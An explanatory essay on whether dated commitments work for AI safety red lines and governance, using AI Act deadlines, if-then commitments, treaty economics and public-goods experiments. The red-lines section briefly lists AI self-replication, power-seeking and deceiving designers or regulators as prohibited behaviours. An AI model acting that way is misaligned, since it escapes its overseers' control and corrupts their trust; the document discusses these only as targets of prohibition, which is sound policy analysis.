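# Do fixed-deadline commitments work for AI safety red lines and governance goals?

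## What a fixed-deadline commitment is and what it means for one to work

A fixed-deadline commitment is a public promise to do, stop or agree on something by a specific calendar date. Governments have made such promises about greenhouse gases, extinctions, poverty and chemical weapons for decades, and campaigners and companies have more recently applied the practice to artificial intelligence. In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A civil-society campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, had already asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Both are requests, and they become commitments only if governments adopt the dates as their own.

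### The parts of a commitment

Judging a commitment requires knowing six things: who is making it, what they promise to do, by when, how it will be measured, who will check, and what happens if they fail. European data-protection law specifies nearly all of these for a company that suffers a personal data breach. The company must notify a named supervisory authority within seventy-two hours or face fines.

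AI rules are patchier. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laws, guidelines and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most capable models. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents. Only three set both a reporting deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Another, in the EU's AI Act of 2024, is backed by fines but requires the report only "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty with no stated deadline has no point at which anyone can breach it. This is the clearest argument for giving a commitment a fixed date.

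Of the 127 prohibitions in the same dataset, 56 percent also don't say who would detect a breach, and more than half of the rest leave the regulated party to monitor itself. How much this matters depends on the promise. Anyone can check in July whether a government passed a law it had promised by June, but outsiders can't tell just from a deadline passing whether a model in a company's own data centre lacks an ability the company promised it wouldn't have.

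Missing the deadline may bring a fine, embarrassment or nothing at all. It may also bring a default consequence, which takes effect automatically if the date passes without any agreement or action. All these parts affect a commitment's credibility, which is how likely informed observers think the promiser is to keep it.

### Four kinds of date, and a promise without one

An outcome target is a promise that a measured quantity will reach a stated level by a date. The US Congress set one in the Clean Water Act when it required all water pollution to end by 1985. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) cites this as a standard that was out of reach. Outcome targets are awkward because the promiser rarely controls the quantity. The state of a river, for example, depends on rainfall and farm prices as well as on what Congress does.

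An agreement deadline is a date by which parties are supposed to agree on rules. Guterres's one-year call would create one if states accepted it. Parties can meet such a deadline without carrying out the rules, and negotiators who run short of time can usually meet it by agreeing on less.

A law also needs a date on which it starts to apply, often well after its adoption. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and its rules for high-risk systems built into products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2027. By default, the duties would begin on those dates whether or not anyone was ready. The technical standards and the national bodies that were to oversee compliance were both late. EU lawmakers gave the matter "utmost priority", according to the announcement in EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline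 rules* (2026), and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. So the approaching default did get lawmakers to act in time, but they used that time to agree on a postponement.

A scheduled review commits the parties only to look at an issue again at a set time. The European Union's AI Act requires periodic review of its list of banned practices, and lawmakers cited that duty in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) when they added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. Climate agreements such as the Paris Agreement use a larger version called pledge and review, in which each party sets its own pledge and all pledges are examined periodically. Some such systems add a ratchet mechanism, a rule that each new pledge must be at least as strong as the last. These rules can backfire because of the ratchet effect, in which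 a party holds back because it expects that pledging or performing well now will bring tougher demands later.

An if-then commitment has no calendar date. In the form Holden Karnofsky laid out in his primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y ready, and must delay deployment or further development until it does. X is a capability threshold, a measured level of AI ability that triggers the obligation. In the primer's worked example, the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model reaches this threshold may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain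 its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot manage this should neither deploy nor keep the model.

Commitments tied to a capability threshold let people who disagree about the pace of AI sign the same text. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year expects the safeguards next year, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to do little beyond testing. A calendar date forces them to argue about timing. But anyone can tell when a date has arrived, whereas a capability threshold works only if somebody tests the model well. The Carnegie Endowment primer includes a partial remedy, a buffer that starts the obligation when tests suggest a model is getting close to the threshold. The two forms can also be combined. Sixteen companies announced that they would have threshold-based frameworks by the time of a 2025 summit in France, so the deadline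 applied to writing the frameworks, not to the safeguards in them.

### Red lines

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that advocates want to prohibit outright, whatever its benefits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition, however well they might be managed. But the term is used loosely. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), it means a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments, which is closer to an if-then commitment.

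Some red lines limit how people use a system, and others limit how the system itself behaves. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives examples of both. A limit on use applies to people, so a fraudster may not direct a system to imitate someone's voice, even if the system can do it. A limit on behaviour applies to the system's design, and therefore to its developer, who must ensure that the system never passes itself off as human, even when a user orders it to.

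Whether a rule prohibits a capability or a use determines when anyone can catch a violation. Testers can check a model's capabilities before release, but nobody can detect a forbidden use until someone attempts it. Most existing rules prohibit uses. Schwab and colleagues counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes, and none defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The image ban that European Union lawmakers added in 2026 mixes these types. A person or firm using an AI system breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such material. Providers may still develop the underlying capability.

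A red line on behaviour also has to be precise enough to test. Self-replication is much easier to test for than "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions. A tester for power-seeking has to decide whether a persuasive answer counts, or a request for more computing power for a harmless goal. But one interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it.

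In March 2024 a group of leading scientists, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. It has five red lines, each opening with a variant of "No AI system should". They cover self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, damaging cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators. The lines have no dates, and an end date would make no sense because nobody wants a ban on self-replicating AI to expire. The scientists did want tests for the lines to exist before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them, which is a kind of deadline but has no fixed date.

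A promise to agree on red lines by the end of next year is different from a promise never to cross them. Governments make the first promise, and they have kept it if there is an agreed text by the deadline. The second falls mainly on developers and users, who have to keep it indefinitely. A treaty conference can meet its deadline and a developer can still cross the line a week later. A line can also hold for years without any agreement because no system is able to cross it yet.

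The date in a time-bound red line has to be a deadline for agreeing on the prohibition, putting it into force, or having the means to verify it. EU lawmakers adopted the image ban, which has no end date, in June 2026. It took effect on 2 December, the date given in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Three meanings of "work"

A deadline can work in three senses. The promiser may meet it, which lawyers call compliance. The promise may lead people to do more than they would otherwise have done, which Raustiala calls effectiveness. Or the underlying problem may improve. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, calls this problem solving and suggests that it is the core concern.

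Compliance is the easiest to observe and the least informative. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect (evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures), and whalers changed almost nothing. The states of the former Soviet Union complied perfectly with many environmental treaties in the 1990s because their economies had collapsed. A rule can also affect behavior when most people break it. Most drivers exceed speed limits, yet when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of reasonableness, the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent within months, though most of the fast drivers came from other states. In Raustiala's account, what matters is how demanding a rule is compared with what people would have done anyway.

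What they were going to do anyway is the counterfactual: the course of events had nobody made the commitment. Researchers cannot observe it and have to estimate it. Bernauer (1995), in *The effect of international environmental institutions*, accordingly splits the work into steps, measuring first how far the parties attained a goal and then how much the institution contributed. Young gives a formula that puts the pieces on one scale:

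E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance, NR is the performance expected without the regime (the treaty and its surrounding rules), and CO is the collective optimum, the best result the parties could have reached together. A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything possible. Young finds the measure attractive in concept but hard to apply, which is unsurprising because NR and CO are both hypothetical.

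An invented case shows how the tests can give different results. Two countries share a lake, and in 2020 each country's factories discharge 100 tonnes of phosphorus into it. Each government promises to cut its country's annual discharge by 2030.

| Tonnes per year | Northern country | Southern country |
|---|---|---|
| Promised level for 2030 | 80 | 40 |
| Actual level in 2030 | 75 | 60 |
| Level without the promise | 75 | 90 |
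| Best attainable level | 20 | 20 |
| Score on Young's formula | 0 | 0.43 |

The northern country did better than it promised, but only because its old factories were closing anyway. The southern country missed its target by 20 tonnes, but its promise still kept 30 tonnes a year out of the lake. A journalist who checked only whether each country met its target would praise the northern government, although the southern promise did more to reduce pollution. Suppose also that farm runoff, which neither promise covered, grew by 80 tonnes over the decade. Factory discharges fell by 65 tonnes in all, so the lake now receives 15 tonnes more than it did in 2020. Without the southern promise, the increase would have been larger.

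### Why most of the evidence comes from other fields

Most of the evidence on dated promises comes from climate, biodiversity and development policy. Governments have set numerical targets in these areas for decades, including many in the Sustainable Development Goals, and many of the deadlines have passed. Few AI deadlines have fallen due. Environmental researchers also have enough treaties to compare. Young reports that in one dataset of 37 cases, half of the regimes changed behaviour and 35 percent played a significant part in solving the problem. Those figures cover whole regimes, so they don't measure what a deadline adds. Young also warns that success depends heavily on context, and that some of the most notable features of the ozone regime would be unworkable for climate change.

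A small number of developers, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, whereas greenhouse gases come from countless farms, power stations and vehicles. An agreement among a few governments could therefore, in principle, cover nearly all frontier AI development. But most governments that might sign have no such developer to regulate, and if either the United States or China refused, a large part of frontier development would fall outside the agreement.

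AI also changes very fast. A country's emissions in five years will probably be similar to today's, and a negotiator can choose a target with that in mind. Researchers describe the pace of AI by a doubling time, which is how long a given measure of capability takes to double. If the doubling time is one year, then by a deadline three years away the measure will be eight times its level on the day of the promise.

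## Why a date might change behaviour: the theory

A country that wants to clean up a lake by 2030 can do so without telling anyone, so announcing the date changes what the country does only if it changes what somebody expects to gain or lose. Economists and game theorists have described several ways this could happen or fail.

### Binding a later government

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), makes the classic argument for a government limiting its own future choices. One of its examples is a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds houses. If people were sure the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, it will make sense for the government to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Nobody is short-sighted and the government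 does what is best at each moment, yet the result is worse than if a law had banned building there.

Economists call this time inconsistency: the plan that is best today stops being best once other people have acted on it. In a two-period version, people make a decision x₁ now and x₂ later, the government sets a policy π₂ later, and S measures how well society does. A government that could bind itself today would choose π₂ so that

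∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

A government that decides again in the second period drops the last term, because x₁ has already happened. That term represents how expecting a policy changes what people do beforehand. If nobody acts on the expectation, the term is zero and the government had no reason to promise anything early.

A date should help most where other people have to invest before it arrives. Any company that foresaw the postponement of the European Union's rules on high-risk AI had less reason to prepare for them.

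This argument supports rules in general, and a calendar date is only one kind of rule. Kydland and Prescott note that a rule can also depend on events people can observe, as an if-then commitment does. Announcing a rule doesn't bind anyone, because in their account no mechanism makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their policy affect decisions today. In the flood plain example, a law against building works. A dated promise has the same effect only if breaking it brings serious consequences for whoever made it.

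### What a missed date costs

Suppose a government would lose 10 units, counting both money and votes, by keeping a pledge, and 30 if it missed the pledge and somebody noticed and punished it. If the chance of punishment is 20 percent, the expected penalty is 6, so the government breaks the pledge. At 50 percent, the expected penalty is 15, so it keeps the pledge. The expected penalty equals the loss from keeping the pledge when the chance of punishment is one in three.

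A date can raise that chance because it sets a day when a journalist can ask whether the government kept its promise. How often anyone asks is an empirical question.

The calculation changes when the deadline falls after the term of the leader who set it. For example, a deadline might be eight years away and require work to start now, while the leader has a one-in-four chance of still being in office when it arrives.

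| Situation | Chance of still being in office | Chance of detection and punishment | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice, if keeping costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date within the term, weak scrutiny | 100% | 20% | 6 | Break |
| Date within the term, strong scrutiny | 100% | 50% | 15 | Keep |
| Date eight years away, strong scrutiny | 25% | 50% | 3.75 | Break |
| Date eight years away, certain punishment | 25% | 100% | 7.5 | Break |

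In the last row, even certain punishment isn't enough to make the leader keep the pledge. The incentive is weaker still if the work can wait until the final years, because the leader gets credit for announcing the target and leaves the work to a successor. Voters may also be less angry with the successor, who never made the promise. If that halves the penalty to 15, a 50 percent chance of punishment gives an expected penalty of 7.5, and the successor breaks the pledge too.

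Interim dates can fix this. If the work is split into four two-year steps, each step costs 2.5 and missing it carries a penalty of 7.5. With a 50 percent chance of punishment, the expected penalty for missing a step is 3.75. That is more than the step costs, so whoever is in office has a reason to take it. This assumes that missing a quarter of the target brings a quarter of the full penalty, but in practice a small miss may bring no penalty.

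### Agreeing on a moment, and on a text

Sometimes the parties already want to act together and only need to agree on when. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people in this position look for an option that stands out, because each expects the other to look for it too. Filan (2018), in *Insights From the Book 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, points out that such focal points also matter in bargaining, where the parties can talk. Many possible deals are better for both sides than no deal, so where each side stops conceding depends on where it expects the other to stop. The end of a calendar year is an obvious focal point. It could help governments that would each accept a ban on some use of AI if the others did, but it gives no reason to join to a government that would rather continue while the others hold back.

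Deadlines can also produce concessions when missing them has a serious consequence, but an easy extension removes that pressure. Imagine two governments that would each gain 50 points from a treaty and lose 1 for every month of delay. Early on, a government that holds out for a better clause loses 1 point and might win 10, so both hold out. If the talks really end on 31 December, holding out that night risks the whole 50, and one government gives way. But if the chair can extend the talks to January, a government that holds out again loses only 1.

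Simsek and Yildiz, in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, model another reason for delay. Their negotiators know how strong they are today but can be too optimistic that some event, such as an election, will make them stronger, so they have a reason to wait for it. If a deadline falls shortly after a major election, negotiators might therefore spend most of the months before the deadline waiting for the election.

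A prohibition doesn't need a deadline. A demand for action does, because without one the other side can always put it off. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* use the example of the American threat to respond to a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The threat had no time limit, so the United States could set its tripwire and wait. Undated threats are eroded by "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to trigger the response. Developers could erode a red line against self-replicating AI in the same way, by releasing a series of systems that are each slightly more autonomous than the last.

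### Free riding

All this assumes that somebody can punish a broken promise, which is often not true between countries. Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 3 and benefits every country, itself included, by 1. If all ten cut, each ends up 7 better off. A country that skips its own cut while the other nine go ahead gains 9, and a country that cuts alone loses 2. Each country does better by skipping whatever the others do, so a pledge without enforcement doesn't change its behaviour, and neither does adding a date to the pledge.

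Barrett (1994) used two models to study environmental treaties that no third party can enforce. In both, the treaties did little better than no treaty when many countries shared the resource. Other economists have since narrowed that conclusion. Karp and Simon (2012) showed that the prediction of small coalitions came from the examples economists had been using, and that under other conditions a large coalition can be stable even when there is a lot to gain from cooperating. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that a small coalition can grow over time if its members cooperate only partially. Barrett's result is still a good first guess for a large treaty that no one can enforce. Frontier AI has fewer players, which should help, but two close rivals may also have more to gain from continuing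 while the other stops.

### Harstad's model of pledge and review

Nearly every country has made a pledge under the Paris Agreement, many of them substantial. The economist Bård Harstad tries to explain why in *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2022). In his model, each party proposes only its own contribution, all at the same time, and then everyone accepts or rejects the whole set. If anyone rejects it, they start again after a delay that leaves them worse off.

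In theory, pledges stay above business as usual only if each party is unsure how much the others will tolerate, so that a low offer might make the deal fail. If everyone knows how patient everyone else is, each party can offer slightly less than the others expect, since they will accept a small disappointment to avoid the delay. Every party reasons this way, and the pledges fall to business as usual.

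*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) gives a two-player example. Each player has 12 units and can pledge some of them to a common pot, which pays each player three quarters of its total. If both pledge everything, each gets 18. If either rejects the pledges, both get a fallback payment. When the fallback is 12 for certain, the players end up pledging 2 or nothing. The incentives change if each player's fallback is 6 or 18 with equal chance and is revealed only after the pledges are in. A player who pledges nothing to a partner who has pledged everything gets 21 if the partner accepts. But a partner with a fallback of 18 will refuse, and the player who pledged nothing then gets 12 on average. Pledging nothing therefore yields an average of 16.5, less than the 18 from pledging everything. Players in the laboratory did not behave quite like this.

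In the general model, a party gives more weight to another's interests when the other is patient and hard to predict. It gives them less weight when the two tend to become patient at the same time, because the other is then most likely to reject a proposal when a delay would do the first party little harm. Harstad adds that a leader's patience may depend on the chance of staying in office.

A companion paper, Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, adds the choice of whether to join at all. Each member's pledge beyond business as usual is

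x = w(n − 1)α/β

where n is the number of members, w is the weight each puts on the others' interests, α is the benefit from another member's cut, and β reflects how quickly costs rise. For a given membership, a lower w means smaller pledges. But a lower w also makes joining less onerous, and the largest stable group has about 1 + 2/w members. With w = 1, as in hard bargaining over a joint deal, that is three countries. With w = 1/10 it is 21. In both cases w(n − 1) equals 2, so each member pledges the same amount and the larger group cuts far more in total.

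This defence of weak pledges works only if tougher bargaining would drive countries away. If they would all join anyway, a low w just makes everyone do less. On Harstad's illustrative figures, a core of committed countries should prefer the Paris procedure only if the core has 28 members or fewer. Using a related model, Eichner and Schopf (2021) find in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* that in a large set of economies a Kyoto-style agreement is better for everyone than a Paris-style one, even though it attracts fewer countries.

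In Harstad's analysis, pledges become outdated if the commitment period is long, because the clean technology built in the meantime makes deeper cuts worthwhile. If the period is short, countries invest too little because they know that what they build now will affect what they have to promise in the next round. In the basic model, the extra investment shrinks through the period and reaches zero in the last stretch before the pledges expire.

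An agreement with a final date and nothing after it has a worse problem. In the last period, members have no future cooperation to lose, so they have no reason to comply. They can foresee this one period earlier, so they have no reason to comply then either, and the same reasoning applies to every period back to the first. Harstad sees this as a reason the Paris Agreement requires new pledges every five years.

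### When a strong pledge makes the next one harder

Renewing a commitment creates another difficulty, the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed it in an enterprise whose targets rise when it performs well. The same effect can also appear when a government's first pledge becomes the floor for its second.

Suppose a government can pledge a cut of 10 or 20 in each of two periods. Cutting may turn out cheap or expensive in the second period, with equal chance. These are its net gains:

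| Pledge | First period | Second period, if cheap | Second period, if expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

With no floor, the government first pledges 20. It then pledges 20 again if cutting is cheap and drops to 10 if it is expensive. With a floor, an opening pledge of 20 is worth 6 plus the average of 6 and −6, or 6 in total. An opening pledge of 10 is worth 4 plus the average of 6 and 1, or 7.5. The government therefore opens with 10, half of what it would pledge without the floor, and its second pledge is the same as it would have been.

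The result depends on the payoff in the bad case. If it were −2 instead of −6, opening with 20 would be worth 8. The government would then pledge 20, and the floor would stop it from backing down when cutting becomes expensive, as the rule was meant to do.

A floor also prevents a party from responding to free riders by cutting back its own contributions. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, simulated groups in which half the members never contribute and half adjust to what the others give. A ratchet produced the same total as free choice when average opening contributions fell from 25 to about 10 out of 100. If people open more cautiously than that, the ratchet produces a lower total than free choice.

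The ratchet effect also requires a party that can't switch to a competitor. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied firms that raise their demands on productive workers, and found that labour-market competition nearly eliminated the effect. Governments don't have this option with climate treaties, because there is no rival treaty to join.

### The value of waiting

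A government may also have an honest reason to put off committing. Suppose a safeguard costs 10, can't be undone, and is equally likely to be worth 25 or nothing. Committing today gives an expected gain of 2.5. If waiting a year would reveal which it is, the government could adopt the safeguard only if it is worth 25, for an expected gain of 7.5. The expected gain from waiting is 5 higher, so waiting is better unless a year without the safeguard does more than 5 worth of harm.

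This gain from keeping a choice open, which economists call option value, is also a reason to spread a commitment out over time. *Joint Ownership of Production Projects as a Commitment Device against Interest Groups* (Berardi and Seabright, 2020) describes projects where the results of one stage provide information about the next, so investors can use what they learned from earlier stages when investing in later ones.

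There is usually more to learn next year, so a decision can be put off repeatedly. A fixed date ends the delay but risks locking in the wrong measure. An if-then commitment to install the safeguard would capture the full 7.5 and still bind a later government that would rather not pay, provided a reliable test result arrives before the damage.

### Small steps that depend on each other

Schelling suggested in 1960 that parties who don't trust each other can cooperate through small, sequential commitments, each depending on the last. Suppose two countries with ten missiles each agree to disarm. If one destroys all ten and the other cheats, the first is defenceless. If they take turns destroying one missile at a time, the most either can gain by cheating is a lead of one missile.

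Lockwood and Thomas (1999), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, worked out what happens when no step can be reversed. Neither side can retreat, which helps, but neither can punish a cheat by retreating. The only punishment left is to stop advancing. So there has to be something still to come, and the two sides can't jump straight to full cooperation. Write c for the level of cooperation reached in each period, π(own level, other's level) for a side's payoff, and δ for how much it values the next period relative to this one. The process holds together only if, at every step t,

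π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ)/(1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + …

The left side is what a party gets by standing still for ever while the other takes this one step, and the right side is what it gets by carrying on. Cooperation then rises but never reaches the full level. If payoffs change smoothly, cooperation levels off below full, because near full cooperation another joint step is worth very little, while skipping one's own step still saves something. More patient parties get closer to full cooperation. Allowing a little backsliding also helps, because it restores some power to punish.

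Irreversible steps can also leave a project unfinished. In Admati and Perry's *Joint Projects Without Commitment* (1991), partners take turns paying into a shared project and can't get their money back, and some worthwhile projects are never completed. When partners pay only once pledges cover the whole cost, the outcome is efficient. Most treaties similarly take effect only after enough countries have joined.

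### Predictions

If these models describe real governments and companies, researchers should find that:

- Promisers keep dated pledges more often when the date falls within their own term and somebody else checks the result. A fair test has to compare targets of similar difficulty.
- Where others must invest in advance, they start well before the date, but only if they believe in it. Once authorities have moved a deadline, people prepare less for the new one.
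- Negotiators settle close to the deadline, unless they expect an extension.
- A no-backsliding rule lowers first pledges. Total effort may go either way, depending on how cautious the parties become.
- Frequent small commitments achieve more than a single large one, provided each party can see whether the others took the last step.
- Letting parties set their own pledges brings in more of them, but gets less from each than hard bargaining would with the same members.
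- Effort fades as a final date approaches, and compliance holds up better where another round is already on the calendar.

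## Laboratory experiments on pledges, ratchets and deadlines

Economists test such predictions by paying people to play the public goods game. In Gallier and colleagues' version, four players each get 100 units of money per round and decide how much to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays half a unit to each player. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 200, and if nobody gives, each keeps 100. But a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything gets 250, so a purely selfish player never gives. Real players usually start by giving about half, then cut back when they see others giving less. In this experiment, average contributions fell from 46 in the first round to 11 in the fifth.

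Experimenters can have some groups play without any promises, add a pledge, a review or a rule against backsliding for other groups, and measure the difference. This gives them a baseline that real treaties lack, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

### Reviewing pledges

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a review process without enforcement. They put 195 German students into groups of five and gave each student 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 and 15 expensive chips worth €1. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 reduced the risk of that loss, to zero at 100. Players set a non-binding group target, made non-binding individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, players also graded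 each other on the German school scale, either after pledging, halfway through contributing or at the end.

The reviews raised pledges and, in two of the three versions, clearly raised targets. The largest rise in contributions was 19 percent, in the version with grades at the end, and even that could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). But with only nine or ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Such an effect would matter, since the average risk of the €20 loss was 62 percent in the groups with grades at the end and 84 percent in groups without a review.

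Groups that chose the maximum target of 100 chips gave 70 on average, and groups that chose lower targets gave 59. More cooperative groups may choose higher targets, so this difference doesn't show that ambitious targets raise contributions. Almost everyone who pledged little gave little, but contributions varied among people who pledged a lot.

Reviewers have more influence if they can reject a pledge. Lippert and Tremewan had 310 people in Auckland play their two-player game for 20 rounds, with a new partner each round. In three of the four versions, either partner could reject the pledges, in which case both got their fallback payments. When the fallback was fixed, players pledged 7.6 of their 12 units, while theory predicts either 2 or 0. When the fallback was uncertain, they pledged 6.2 instead of the predicted 12.

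After rejections, contributions averaged 5.5 with the fixed fallback and 3.3 with the uncertain one, compared with 2.6 in the ordinary game. Payoffs were about 10 percent higher in all three versions with a veto. Lippert and Tremewan suggest the veto lets people make a generous offer without risk, since they can withdraw it if their partner offers little. But the software carried out every pledge both partners accepted, and treaties have no such guarantee.

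*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports an experiment that came closer to a series of fixed-term commitments. In it, 371 people in Singapore played in groups of three for up to 18 rounds. Producing more earned a player more but raised everyone's risk of losing the round's income, which was 36 percent if each player produced 20 units. After three rounds without an agreement, players in the pledge versions proposed limits on their own production every three rounds, voted on the set of proposals and decided individually whether to join.

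Most players in this experiment joined and kept their pledges, but the pledges were too weak to reduce production. Fines for exceeding a pledge made no difference either. Players could avoid them by pledging little or staying out. Peer ratings, with a tree planted in the winner's name, also did not reduce production.

### Rules against backsliding

The ratchet effect is easy to produce in a laboratory. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) reports a five-period game with 340 players in 85 groups of four. Some groups could choose their contributions freely each period, some could not reduce them, and some had to raise them every period. The table shows cooperation on a scale where 0 is what a selfish player would contribute and 100 is best for the group.

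| Rule | First period | Last period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 49 | 29 | 40 |
| Contributions cannot fall | 11 | 32 | 22 |
| Contributions must rise | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The ratchet cut cooperation roughly in half, though it would not have changed total contributions if all the players had been selfish. Cooperation probably fell because players feared being exploited by free riders. The groups played the five-period game five times. Under a ratchet, people who had given more than their partners in one game reduced their cooperation by 7 to 9 points in the next, whereas having given more made almost no difference under free choice.

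In a 2024 experiment with 368 players, Gallier and colleagues found a much weaker effect. Average contributions were 31.5 under free choice and 28.7 with a ratchet, a difference that could be due to chance. Players again started cautiously under the ratchet, giving 21 in the first round compared with 46 under free choice. By the fifth round they were giving 36, while contributions under free choice had dropped to 11.

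Two differences between the experiments probably explain much of this. Free contributions collapsed faster in 2024, so a rule that stopped them from falling could make a larger difference. The 2024 players also played the five-round game only once. In the earlier experiment, the gap between free choice and the rule requiring contributions to rise grew from 12 points in the first game to 24 in the fifth. The later experiment may have ended before players had learned to be cautious.

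The 2024 experiment also tested small steps by having some groups make five decisions per round instead of one, each time adding to what they had already given. Average contributions rose from 31.5 to 59.5 under free choice and from 28.7 to 58.4 with the ratchet. Players gave about 18 units in the first of the five decisions, but kept adding when they saw others doing the same. These steps were also irreversible, because players couldn't take back what they had given within a round. As Schelling had argued, small steps limit what a player can lose to a cheat.

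This may also explain why a no-backsliding rule helped in two older experiments that Gallier and Sturm review, by Dorsey (1992) and Kurzban and colleagues (2001). Players could revise their pledges continuously until time ran out, so they could raise a pledge slightly, wait for others to follow and raise it again. Each new period began from zero, so a pledge in one period did not bind them in the next. A ratchet seems to help within a single negotiation but to hurt when the pledge from one negotiation becomes the minimum for the next.

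Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, tried to raise cooperation under the ratchet by adding a shared minimum. Every player proposed a minimum, and the lowest proposal applied to everybody's first contribution. Average cooperation was 49 percent when the minimum was binding, against 24.5 percent with the ratchet alone. When the minimum was only a recommendation, cooperation was about 34 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from the ratchet alone.

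Groups with the recommended floor reached 49 percent in the first of five games, slightly more than groups with the enforced floor. By the fifth game they had fallen to about 30 percent, and their opening contributions averaged less than the minimum they had just agreed to. Groups with the enforced floor had risen to 55 percent. Early success under a voluntary code may therefore be weak evidence of how people will behave once they have seen others ignore it.

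Alt and colleagues took 57 of their 116 groups from Gallier and Sturm's data, so their result isn't an independent replication of the ratchet effect. In the new sessions alone, cooperation was again lower with the ratchet, but there were too few groups to rule out chance.

### One commitment for everyone

Parties can also negotiate a single number that applies to all of them. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three procedures in an experiment with 500 people in Munich. Groups of four negotiated for three minutes, then decided how much to invest in a common project. In most sessions the players had different amounts of money and different stakes in the project.

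Under the first procedure, each participant chose their own commitment. Under another, participants had to agree unanimously on a list of what each would invest. Under the uniform procedure, everyone proposed a minimum for all participants, and the lowest proposal became the minimum. The table shows investment as a share of the best level for the group.

| Procedure | With enforcement | Without enforcement |
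|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% |
| Negotiated list of different commitments | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum | 83% | 52% |

The uniform minimum without enforcement did better than individual commitments with enforcement. A player could safely propose a high number, because nobody had to promise more than anybody else. The negotiated lists did badly mainly because players reached agreement in only 43 percent of negotiations. When all four players had the same money and stakes, the lists did as well as the uniform minimum, presumably because equal shares were a focal point.

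A red line has some of the same appeal, since one prohibition applies to everyone. But adopting the lowest proposal is risky in a large group, where one reluctant member can reduce the commitment to nothing, so Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest starting with a smaller club of major countries.

Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, repeated the comparison in a more realistic setting. They organised six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland, where 120 student delegates represented ten countries or blocs. At each conference, one committee set individual emissions targets for 2030, 2040 and 2050, while another negotiated a uniform carbon price for the same years. Averaged over the three dates, the individual targets cut emissions by about 5 percent from the 2010 level and the carbon prices cut them by about 20 percent, though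 the difference was statistically clear only for 2050.

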